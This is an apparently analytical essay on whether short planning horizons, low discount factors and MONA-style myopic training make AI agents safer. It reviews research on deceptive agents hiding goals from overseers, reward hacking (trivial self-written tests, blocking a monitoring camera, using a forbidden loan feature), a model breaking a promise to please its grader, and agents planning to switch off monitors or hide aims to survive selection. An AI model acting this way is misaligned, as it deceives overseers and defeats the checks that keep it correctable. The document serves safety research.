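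The ideal feedback on an action is its long-run value. Let Q\*(s, a) be the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent trained at γ = 0 on feedback equal to Q\* learns to pick the action with the highest Q\*, as an optimal agent does under ordinary training. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in ten steps, the options are worth 1 and 1.81 at γ = 0.99. If the supervisor gives those two numbers as immediate feedback, even an agent trained at γ = 0 learns to wait ten steps. To do well in unfamiliar situations, the agent has to estimate long-run consequences, so Ngo saw little reason to expect it would stop thinking about them.

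He also showed how to convert in the other direction. Let M(s, a) be any immediate approval that a supervisor might give, and define a reward

R = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Train an ordinary agent with discount factor γ on this reward. If the best it can do from s′ is worth max M(s′, a′), then action a is worth

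M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′) + γ · max M(s′, a′) = M(s, a)

so each action's long-run value equals its approval, and both kinds of training favour the same policy. For example, suppose the supervisor gives drafting an email an approval of 0.8, and the best action in the next state gets 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the converted reward for drafting is 0.8 − 0.81 = −0.01. The ordinary agent adds the discounted value of the next state, 0.81, and again values drafting at 0.8.

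This equivalence holds only if the designer changes the feedback along with γ. If the designer lowers γ to 0.9 but leaves the task rewards alone, the best policy changes and the agent takes the immediate reward of 1. Ngo's argument applies mainly to designers who lower γ and then try to make the agent useful again by rewarding actions for their expected long-term results.

Shah accepted the conversion but thought the main benefit of using approval was that small errors in it probably won't make catastrophic behaviour optimal, whereas small errors in a reward function can. He gave the example of a boat-racing game in which the agent went round in circles instead of racing. A human judging each action would not have approved of the circling. Shah also saw no point in converting approval into reward, because approval already shows which action deserves credit, and the agent has to work that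 out again after the conversion.

Ngo replied with the example of a supervisor who approves of actions according to how many berries she expects them to yield. If gathering power is a good way to get berries, the agent will learn to gather power. Shah answered that the supervisor would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries. Ngo doubted that she would always notice. A series of actions might gradually lead her to expect a very good final state, and if she reviewed the whole series before judging it, she would approve of every step. Turner thought such a plan unlikely because many separate approvals would all have to favour steps of the same dangerous policy. Ngo replied that these judgements aren't independent, since the supervisor applies the same standard to each.

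Shah and Ngo disagreed mainly about whether people can judge an action without predicting its results. Shah thought they often do. Most people reject killing one patient to save five with the organs, and he doubted that they calculate outcomes first. Ngo expected that for agents capable of new strategies, approving an action would amount to predicting its consequences. They agreed that myopic training probably doesn't produce myopic thinking. Shah was defending approval as a safer kind of feedback, so his argument offers little support for lowering γ while keeping an automated task reward.

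### Farsighted behaviour without farsighted preferences

An agent that gives no weight to later rewards may still behave as if it did. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, 2021) explores this with a button that gives the agent +1 reward in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that leaves the button alone gives up reward now for more reward later, which the paper treats as a simple model of deception, so the designer wants the agent to press it. An agent that gives the next episode a weight of more than 0.1 will not press the button, because the later loss outweighs the gain. At a weight of 0, it should press every time.

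The agent might still refrain because its choices are correlated across time. The agent in each episode is much like the one before, so it may treat its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor did. Suppose the two choose alike with probability p. If the agent presses, it expects 1 − 10p, because with probability p its predecessor also pressed and left it the penalty. If it refrains, it expects −10(1 − p). Refraining looks better whenever p is above 0.55, and at p = 1 it is better by 9. The agent can reason this way without valuing the future, because it takes its own restraint as a sign of a low penalty in the present episode.

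Whether the agent reasons this way depends on its decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its action causes. Its predecessor has already chosen, so pressing adds 1 either way, and the agent presses. Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory that always defects against copies of itself. Causal decision theory meets much of their specification, but they expect causal agents to rewrite themselves, because agents that cooperate with their copies do better on many problems. A commenter on the post argues that ordinary policy-gradient training, such as REINFORCE, already favours defection if training includes similar situations. REINFORCE credits an action only for the reward that follows it, so cooperation with copies seems more likely to matter for agents that learned their reasoning elsewhere.

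An agent may also be unsure which step it is in. In another version of the button, every agent after step 1,000 receives the −10. If the agent assigns probability q to being past that step, its expected immediate reward for pressing is 1 − 10q, so it refrains when q is above 10%. It needs no unusual decision theory to do this, since it is only avoiding a penalty it might receive immediately.

Xu and Hubinger also give a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, although both would gain from cooperation. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get −1 each. If only one player cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Xu and Hubinger then add a 50% chance that the players' actions are swapped before the payoffs. With this change, if only one player cooperates, each player's expected payoff is 0.5, the average of 2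 and −1. Cooperating therefore earns 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator, and 0.5 instead of −1 against a defector. Two purely selfish, short-sighted players will both cooperate.

A designer could resolve an agent's uncertainty about which time step it is on by giving it a clock it trusts. Uncertainty about whether it is in training or deployment is harder to remove, because developers want their tests to resemble real use. Xu and Hubinger suggest that an agent in this position may deceive its overseers when it expects to gain more than it would lose. A low γ still helps if the gain would come long after deployment begins, but not if it would come on the current step.

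The last difficulty Xu and Hubinger raise is that an agent can be myopic about any goal. An agent that cares only about the present episode might have the goal of leaving the button alone. Any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic never guarantees that it is safe. They think the most worrying example, an agent whose immediate goal is to do well in training, is unlikely to arise in practice because that goal is more complicated than most training objectives.

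### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether agents trained at γ = 0 really ignore the future. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. At every step it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on the one before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
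|---|---|---|
| Defected on the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

At each step of the test, the agent either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns 1/2 more immediately, whatever the agent did last time, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2 per step after the first. A geometric discounter should cooperate if γ is above 1/2, because the later gain of 1 is then worth more than the immediate loss of 1/2. At γ = 0 it should always defect. Because the test is for myopia, an agent passes by mostly defecting.

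The agent observes nothing, not even its previous move, and its policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. With plain REINFORCE at γ = 0, it learned to defect almost every time. For any fixed value of that number, the agent draws each move independently of the one before, so it is no more likely to have inherited a better position when it cooperates than when it defects. REINFORCE therefore correctly credits defection with the extra 1/2.

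Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After every T steps, it ranks the learners by their reward on the last step, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes their learning rates. Each learner still trained with REINFORCE at γ = 0, yet large populations often ended up cooperating. Shorter intervals made this more common because selection happened more often, and larger populations made it more likely that an unusually cooperative learner would appear and spread.

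The cooperators exceeded the bound on sacrifice. At γ = 0 the tail weight is zero, so an optimal agent would never give up any immediate reward, but they gave up 1/2 at every step. They had one parameter and no observations, so they couldn't plan. They cooperated because selection had copied a disposition that increases later reward.

One of the two mechanisms Krueger and colleagues identify is that selection works over a longer period than a single step. To isolate it, they replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE algorithm that adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1. Over two or more steps, the total can include the reward a cooperative move later brings as well as the reward it gives up.

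The other mechanism is correlation between a learner's successive moves, which explains why population-based training could produce cooperation even at T = 1. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to score 0, while a habitual defector scores −1/2. A learner that switches to defection scores 1/2 once, because it still benefits from its last cooperative move, and then drops to −1/2. Selection on the latest reward alone can therefore favour cooperators. The result is similar to that of Xu and Hubinger's agent, which infers its predecessor's choice from its own, but selection produces it without any reasoning by the learner.

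Correlation can also bias an algorithm that has no outer selection, such as Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. At γ = 0, each estimate is the average reward that followed the action. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, so the agent would defect. But an agent that usually repeats its previous move mostly gets the rewards for defecting twice in a row, −1/2, and for cooperating twice in a row, 0, so it overestimates the value of cooperation.

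In Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning experiment, the agent chose at random 10% of the time. In three of the five runs they display, it went on cooperating 80–90% of the time, and its value estimates for cooperation and defection both hovered around −0.07. This can last because of the payoffs in the table. While the agent mostly cooperates, its occasional defections earn 1/2, so the estimate for defection rises until the agent switches. Repeated defection then earns −1/2, which soon lowers the estimate again. In the runs that settled on defection, the agent tried cooperation almost only after defecting, when cooperation earns −1, so it had no chance to learn that steady cooperation earns more.

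This result is more fragile than the one for population-based training. In all 30 runs, Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an artificial memory of defecting twice for a reward of −1/2 and set its previous move to cooperation. The agent came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of those runs. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. But once cooperation took hold, it persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

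The proposed remedy, context swapping, runs several learners in as many copies of the environment and moves each learner to another copy at every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so other learners score better and selection no longer favours cooperation. Swapping reduced cooperation to near the level of plain REINFORCE in most settings, though cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and T = 1. In the Q-learning runs, swapping prevented agents from cooperating most of the time.

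Context swapping worked less well in a simulated news service, where a recommender learned to predict which articles users would click. The articles it promoted changed users' interests and affected who kept using the service. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy but also made users' interests change faster and further. Recommenders caused more of this drift than the baseline only once their accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit their influence on users. Context swapping made no significant difference to the drift. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies end up with different user populations, and the best recommendations for one may not suit another.

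The agents in these tests are tiny, but outer selection is common in AI development. A company that trains ten versions of an agent at γ = 0.9 and keeps whichever has the best results after three months is selecting for behaviour that produces good results over three months. To keep the agent short-sighted, the company would have to compare versions on short-term results instead, or stop each version from benefiting from its own earlier actions.

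### Goals that reach past the episode

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) asks when training might give an AI a goal that extends beyond the episode. He defines the episode as the period over which an action's consequences can affect the training updates. If an episode lasts a month, training can penalise the model for ignoring what happens in three weeks, but not for ignoring distant galaxies in five trillion years. A model that gives up reward within the month to benefit those galaxies will do worse in training. Carlsmith thinks this basic argument against expecting such goals applies equally to episodes of five minutes and of a year.

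The exception is again a model that earns reward during training as a means to its distant goal. In low-γ training, the effective horizon has the same role as the end of an episode.

Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make distant goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them gets more practice at predicting and paying attention to long-run consequences, and those habits could serve a longer-term goal if one arose. He is tentative about this and finds part of the intuition hard to justify. If he is right, a low γ has some value even though it guarantees nothing, because it gives the agent less practice at long-term planning.

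Short episodes lose this advantage when developers use them to teach long-term aims. Suppose a company wants a model that maximises profit over the next year. It can't wait a year for each training example, so it rewards actions that look likely to raise profit over that year. If this succeeds, the model acquires a goal that extends far past the episode, however low γ was. If it fails, the model may learn to please the evaluators instead. Carlsmith adds that forecasts are noisier than actual results. Evaluators may see that a plan is good for the company in three years but miss the harm it does to others, so they might instil a long-term goal they didn't intend.

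Ngo's equivalence also applies here, with the added problem that the supervisor's estimate of long-run value is imperfect. The length of the episode limits which consequences can affect the feedback directly, but the supervisor can still ask the model to think about consequences that come after the episode ends.

### What kind of reward a trained agent might want

More recent work looks at which goals reinforcement learning tends to produce in language models. Alex Mallen works at Redwood Research, which studies how to use possibly misaligned AI safely. His post *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) considers AIs that want whatever causes training or developers to keep them. These kinds of AI would respond differently to a low γ.

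An AI that seeks reward on the episode wants the total reward for its present task. An AI that seeks return on the action wants only the discounted return that follows its present action. This second AI would get its horizon from the γ used in training, so a low γ would make it short-sighted. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action in the episode then has the same return, so the two AIs behave alike and training can't favour either. If rewards arrive throughout the episode and γ is low, the first AI will sometimes forgo a near reward for a larger late one and get a lower discounted return. Training should then favour the second AI. This is probably the best reason to think that γ can shape what an agent wants. Mallen mentions MONA, the method in the next section, as a way to encourage such AIs deliberately.

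A deployment influence seeker wants developers to keep using it, and will give up reward for that. Its horizon depends on when developers make their choices, so γ doesn't limit it. Mallen describes how an attempt to remove other misaligned AIs could produce a deployment influence seeker. Developers might run an "honest test", truthfully offering the AI control of its own training process inside an isolated container. An AI that wants reward on the present episode should accept and set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that developers will then withdraw the AI. An influence seeker would decline. If developers keep discarding the AIs that fail the test, they may be left with the ones that hide their aims. The developers would then be applying the same kind of outer selection that produced cooperators in Krueger and colleagues' experiment.

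The length of an episode can also be unclear to the AI. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the present one, which may cover part of a conversation or several conversations. An AI has little time to take over anything if it gets its reward after writing one piece of code, but far more if it regards its whole deployment as a single episode.

Mallen also doubts that short-term goals would survive much reflection. Suppose an AI mostly wants immediate reward but has a slight interest in the distant future. That interest gives the AI a reason to preserve it, but the desire for immediate reward gives no similar reason, so the long-term interest may come to dominate. The bound on sacrifice implies that an agent with a low γ would barely resist such a change. The earlier argument that an agent has no reason to raise its own γ doesn't cover this case,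 because it assumed that all of the agent's preferences were discounted at that γ.

A post that Mallen co-wrote, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (March 2026), gives rough probabilities for some of these outcomes. It estimates that a near-future AI that wants reward for its own sake has a 55% chance of caring only about the present episode. It gives a 25% chance that such an AI wants reward beyond the episode and behaves strategically so that training won't change this goal, and a 20% chance that it wants later reward but doesn't protect the goal. The exact numbers are judgements rather than experimental results, but they imply a 45% chance that such an AI wants reward beyond the episode.

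The post's main reason for expecting longer-term goals is that a model may count reward to its other copies as its own, because human writing usually refers to an AI by its model name, as though all its copies were one individual. Training on isolated episodes does little to correct this, but training on episodes that interact could. For example, developers might train a model to confess in a separate episode to any reward hacking, which means getting high reward through behaviour the designer didn't want. A model that cares about future reward might hide the hack so that developers don't fix the loophole, and would then lose reward in the confession episode. Training would therefore penalise the longer-term goal, although the model might respond by learning to conceal the goal better. The post considers interaction between episodes fairly likely in near-future training, which is one reason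 it favours the shorter-term goal.

People outside the developer might also exploit a desire for later reward. Mallen discusses this possibility in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026), and Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) warns that other humans or AIs might influence such a model without breaking into the project that built it. They could, for instance, promise to reward it later. *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* points out that this promise works only if the model cares about reward beyond the present episode. A truly short-sighted agent would ignore the promise unless it believed it was already in a simulation run by a future AI that rewards help immediately, an exception Mallen credits to Carlsmith. No value of γ removes the agent's uncertainty about which step it is in.

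### Measuring whether a model works for its grader

Experiments can partly settle whether trained models pursue reward at all. A model that does what developers want and a model that does whatever earns reward behave identically as long as what developers want is also what earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes them by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

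Researchers wrote sets of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained models further on them. Each set had about 4,600 documents supporting one claim about what somebody prefers. For example, one copy of a model might learn that the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another, while a second copy learns the reverse. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows. The grader and users are given opposite preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The documents never describe an AI acting on these preferences, so the model can't imitate one.

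In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) checked the method by training three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less. The paper reports that this is consistent with Redwood's view that the model had absorbed the hacking less deeply.

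The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers. Results changed much less in comparisons that left out the grader, so the models hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. In some cases the late model explicitly described this choice in its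 written reasoning.

These results count against a strong reading of Turner's claim, since beliefs about reward changed the late model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence of how far ahead it looks. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the same team, says that current models probably want the grader's approval for its own sake, but acknowledges that the measurements fit equally well with a model that seeks approval now to achieve something later. It also warns that training on the documents might have changed the models in other ways, which the team can't rule out because it did not broadly compare their behaviour on unrelated tasks before and after.

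Højmark and colleagues did not vary γ, and their test cannot measure an agent's discounting because all the reward arrives at the same time. Their method could be adapted to measure it. The follow-up proposes changing a model's beliefs about what happens after it pleases or displeases a grader. Researchers could also teach one copy of a model that a larger reward comes at the end of the present task, and another copy that it comes a month later. If models trained at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 responded to the delay in the same way, that would be direct evidence that the training algorithm's discount factor had not carried over to the agent.

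## The case for a hard cut-off with an overseer's foresight

A low γ reduces the weight on distant rewards but never to zero, and it gives the agent little reason to do useful work whose benefits come late. An alternative design addresses these two problems separately. It gives no weight to rewards beyond a fixed number of steps, and an overseer supplies foresight by rewarding each action immediately, based on how promising it looks.

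The main example is MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in January 2025. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from a series of unwanted actions when no single action would have been enough. These hacks can be much harder to detect than single bad actions, because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one and because people may not understand what the series is for.

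### Replacing later rewards with approval

An ordinary reinforcement learner picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. MONA drops the future value and puts an approval reward in its place, so the agent picks the action that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the task's immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. If the agent has to write a report, the overseer might approve of collecting data first because she expects the data to help, without waiting to see whether it does. Without rᴬ, the rule is the same as training at γ = 0.

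The approval can come from a human rater, a hand-written formula, another AI model or even a research project. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the main thing to avoid is basing approval on what happened after the agent acted.

The MONA paper also proves two results about performance. The first is that, with ideal feedback, myopic training favours the same policy as ordinary training, which matches Ngo's objection. The second is that if approval equals the value of the next state under some expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over from the next step. Ngo's objection also applies to hacks, since an overseer who perfectly predicted the measured reward, and approved of actions accordingly, would lead the agent into the same hacks as ordinary training. MONA therefore helps only against hacks whose reward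 the overseer doesn't foresee or doesn't endorse.

A designer can also let the agent look a few steps ahead. The M-step version adds up M rewards, starting with the present one, and then adds approval:

r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(M−1)·r_{t+M−1} + approval at the end of the window

With M = 1 this is basic MONA, and with M as long as the episode it is ordinary training.

### Nearly zero and exactly zero

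Farquhar and colleagues contrast this window with discounting, under which the influence of later rewards falls smoothly. The window can give nearby rewards a high weight and still guarantee that rewards beyond it have no influence, which discounting can't do. To bring the weight on a reward 50 steps away below 0.001, γ has to fall to about 0.87, which leaves a reward ten steps away with only a quarter of its weight. A ten-step window with γ = 1 gives full weight to the next ten rewards and none to the fiftieth.

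The difference between a discount factor near zero and one of exactly zero matters most when two actions earn the same immediate reward. In one of the MONA experiments, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which must pass those tests. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.1, because both are correct, and that the program then earns 0.6 with thorough tests and 1 with trivial ones. The discounted returns are 0.1 + 0.6γ and 0.1 + γ, so an optimal agent hacks the reward by writing trivial tests at every γ above 0, even though their advantage at γ = 0.1 is only 0.04. If training counts only the first reward, both kinds of test are worth 0.1 and the advantage disappears.

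The agent is then indifferent between the two, and the reward gives it no reason to write thorough tests either. Whether it writes them depends on the habits it had before training and on whether the overseer approves of thoroughness.

A cut-off also changes the bound on how much reward an agent will sacrifice now for reward later. With a window of M rewards and no approval, an optimal agent gives up no reward within the window for rewards beyond it. This holds even if those later rewards have no upper limit, whereas the bound for discounting requires one. With approval added, the agent will give up immediate reward to get it, up to an amount that depends on the largest approval reward the overseer can grant.

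### What the agent has reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit of the cut-off as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on some part of its environment if it could better achieve its own objective by controlling that part directly. They find these incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which has a node for each action, state and reward and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. In a diagram with a single decision, the agent has a control incentive on a node exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that node to a reward that counts towards the objective.

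Ordinary training optimizes each action for all the rewards that follow it. The action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on, so the agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. MONA optimizes each action only for the present step's task reward and approval. These depend on the state the action produces but not on any state after that, so the agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards.

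This conclusion depends on the diagram being accurate, and the diagram has no arrow from later events to the present approval. If the overseer waits for results before she approves, the diagram needs that arrow and the control incentives return. The theorem also assumes that the agent pursues the objective in the diagram. As the previous section showed, training on an objective doesn't guarantee this, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with a "character" of its own might pursue hacks that training never encouraged.

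Even if every assumption holds, the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer believe that an action will turn out well, because approval counts towards its objective. It doesn't, however, have reason to spend several steps setting up a situation in which later approval will be easy to get.

### Three experiments

In the test-writing experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on 649 short programming problems. Gemini first wrote ten tests, and a second model graded each test for validity and correctness but not how much of the problem the tests covered. Gemini then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests, with a small penalty for long code. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Ordinary training and MONA used identical rewards, but only ordinary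 training credited the test-writing step with the reward from the program-writing step.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained the ordinary way typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. In one list-sorting problem, every test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. Later in training, the model's programs returned a constant. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. This pattern appeared across ten runs of each method.

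The second experiment used loan applications invented so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. The model first summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised references to nationality. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that relied on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

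The ordinarily trained model scored above that ceiling with almost no penalties from the monitor, while the MONA model stayed close to the ceiling. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality in each application. The score fell sharply for the ordinarily trained model but hardly changed for the MONA model, so only the former was using nationality.

Two findings complicate the loan result. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, and the outcome was much the same. They suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training, so the monitor may have contributed little. They also found that, early in training, a separate model that did not learn could exploit the summaries nearly as well as the trained model could, so the hack needed little coordination between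 the two steps. The trained model learned to coordinate the steps only later.

Camera Dropbox, the third experiment, is a simulated 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects this. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. The second box would make up for 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50, so an agent that counts reward over the whole episode does better by blocking the camera whenever it can.

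Here Farquhar and colleagues varied the window M from one step to the whole episode. They took approval from the value estimates of a policy that solves the task as intended, and added random noise to represent a less reliable overseer. With exact approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended, and hacking became more common as the window grew. With noisy approval, agents with short windows often failed at the task. As the window grew, they became competent and then began to hack. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate window gave good performance without hacking.

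Approval alone didn't prevent the hack, since agents with long windows received it and still blocked the camera. Without approval, the agent needed a longer window to solve the task at all, so a short cut-off wasn't enough to make it useful. It did hack less without approval than with very noisy approval.

A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but settled into honest bidding under both ordinary training and MONA, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

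### Hacks that fit into one step

The test-writing task also has a hack that needs no preparation. At the second step, the model can write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. All the reward arrives at that step, so a cut-off does nothing to discourage the hack. The same is true of sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, and they advise designers to make each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately. The step must also be too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. A weak agent's steps might be long, but a very capable agent could do a lot of damage in one short action, and Farquhar and colleagues don't know how small its steps would have to be. Lowering γ has the same problem, because the present reward has full weight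 at every γ.

### Where the approval comes from

An agent that looks only one step ahead can still learn the hack if the overseer tries to improve her approval by checking how actions turn out. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by changing the loan experiment so that approval came from a simulation. A fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent learned to pass nationality on to the fixed copy because the approval now included the result of the hack, even though the agent's own later actions no longer mattered.

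The MONA paper ranks ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the most cautious method, the overseer asks whether an action would help her finish the task herself. This is very restrictive, because she must be able to carry out the whole plan. In the next method, she predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without watching it continue. The paper describes this as probably the right choice in many cases. She could also delegate the prediction to better-informed people, such as traders in a prediction market. But the traders might notice that a loan summary reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly forecast a high score, without mentioning that the designer wouldn't want nationality revealed. The overseer would then approve a hack she didn't understand.

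Further along the scale, the overseer bases approval on simulated outcomes. At the far end, the overseer lets the agent finish the task and computes its return, which amounts to ordinary training. Moving along this scale improves measured performance but makes the agent less safe.

In most real tasks, nobody has value estimates for the intended solution to use as approval, so the overseer will probably be a learned model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this with two simple classifiers. One estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, the other how likely it was to belong to the hack, and the difference between them served as approval. Heath compared the best learned version with results that the MONA team had released for agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm for neural-network policies:

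| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from a reanalysis of existing data. Both use γ = 1, so discounting does not contribute to the difference between them.

The zero in the third row is much weaker evidence than the zero above it, because the agent failed at the task most of the time, and an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little chance to hack. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, and no learned-approval agent for more than 3,072, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent and honest agent, or it might bring the hacking back. Heath also raises the possibility that the classifiers were too weak to teach any behaviour.

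### A longer window can make things worse

Reward and risk don't necessarily rise with each increase in M, although Camera Dropbox might suggest that they do. Farquhar and colleagues show this with a three-step problem in which the agent chooses between an upper and a lower path at the start. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and earns 91 in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and earns −91.

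Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one produce this result. The upper path is ahead by 1 to −1 after one step, behind by −9 to 9 after two, and ahead again by 91 to −91 after all three. The one-step agent chooses the better path only by luck, because the path with the higher first reward also happens to have the higher total.

With these rewards, a geometric discounter avoids the trap by taking the upper path at every γ. The upper path's discounted return is 1 − 10γ + 100γ², which never falls below 0.75, and the lower path's return is the negative of this. But if the last rewards are 20 and −20 instead, the upper path's return is 1 − 10γ + 20γ², which is negative for γ between about 0.14 and 0.36. An agent in that range takes the lower path and gets a total reward of −11, while agents with a lower or higher γ get 11. So neither extending the cut-off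 nor raising γ reliably improves the result.

The same kind of luck can produce a hack longer than the window. If the preparations happen to pay well within M steps, the agent makes them for that payoff, and once they are in place it can see the rest of the hack. Farquhar and colleagues therefore cannot prove that a window of M steps rules out all hacks longer than M. They think an agent is highly unlikely to complete a long real-world hack without planning it. That seems plausible for elaborate schemes but less so for acquiring money or computer access, which are useful for ordinary work as well as for hacks.

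### A cut-off that moves with the agent

Once the window covers two or more rewards, the agent's preferences become inconsistent over time, as they do with the moving planning window in the first section.

Suppose an agent counts only the current reward and the next nine, and can get either a reward of 1 at step 9 or a reward of 5 at step 10. At step 0, the larger reward is outside its window, so it plans to take the 1. At step 1, both rewards are inside the window, and the agent switches to the 5. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 prefers the 5 from the start, because at step 0 it values the 1 at 0.39 and the 5 at 1.74.

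An overseer who examined the agent's plan at step 0 would see nothing in it aimed at the larger reward. If getting that reward meant switching off a monitor, the agent would plan to do so only once the reward came within its window. The design's main protection is that the agent still can't begin preparations that take longer than its window to produce a reward, but its current plan doesn't reliably show what it will do later.

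Like the hyperbolic discounter described earlier, the agent may also have reason to rewrite itself before its preferences reverse. At step 0 it would give up almost 1 in reward to ensure that it later takes the reward of 1. Basic MONA avoids this problem because it counts only the present reward, so the agent has no preference about what it does at the next step.

Farquhar and colleagues note that with longer windows, the return to the present action depends on the next few actions, and training adjusts each of those to suit its own, later window. They find the combined effect hard to predict but think it is probably more benign than that of ordinary training.

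Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, had already proposed a planner with a moving cut-off. His agent learns a model of the world and uses it to build a "planning world" that ends after N steps. It finds the best action in this planning world, performs that action in the real one, then builds a new planning world from the state it has reached. The agent acts indefinitely but always plans as though only N steps remained.

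Holtman sees three benefits. The agent never invests in new capabilities that pay off only after more than N steps, so its overseers have fewer possible motives to consider. Mistakes in the reward function about the far future have no immediate effect on safety. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could take advantage of its limited horizon by planning further ahead.

The word "immediate" matters in the second benefit, because events in the far future eventually come within N steps, and the agent then acts on any rewards the reward function wrongly assigns to them. The designer gains time to correct the mistake, if somebody notices it. The third benefit depends on the fight lasting longer than N steps.

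Holtman also describes an agent that stops automatically after a set number of steps. Its planning world omits the stop, so the agent plans as though it would keep running and has no direct reason to prevent the stop. This mechanism is easy to confuse with a limit on the planning horizon, but it limits only how long the agent acts.

### A cut-off at a closed door

A cut-off at a fixed date avoids the inconsistency. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent built around such a cut-off. A locked room enforces the cut-off.

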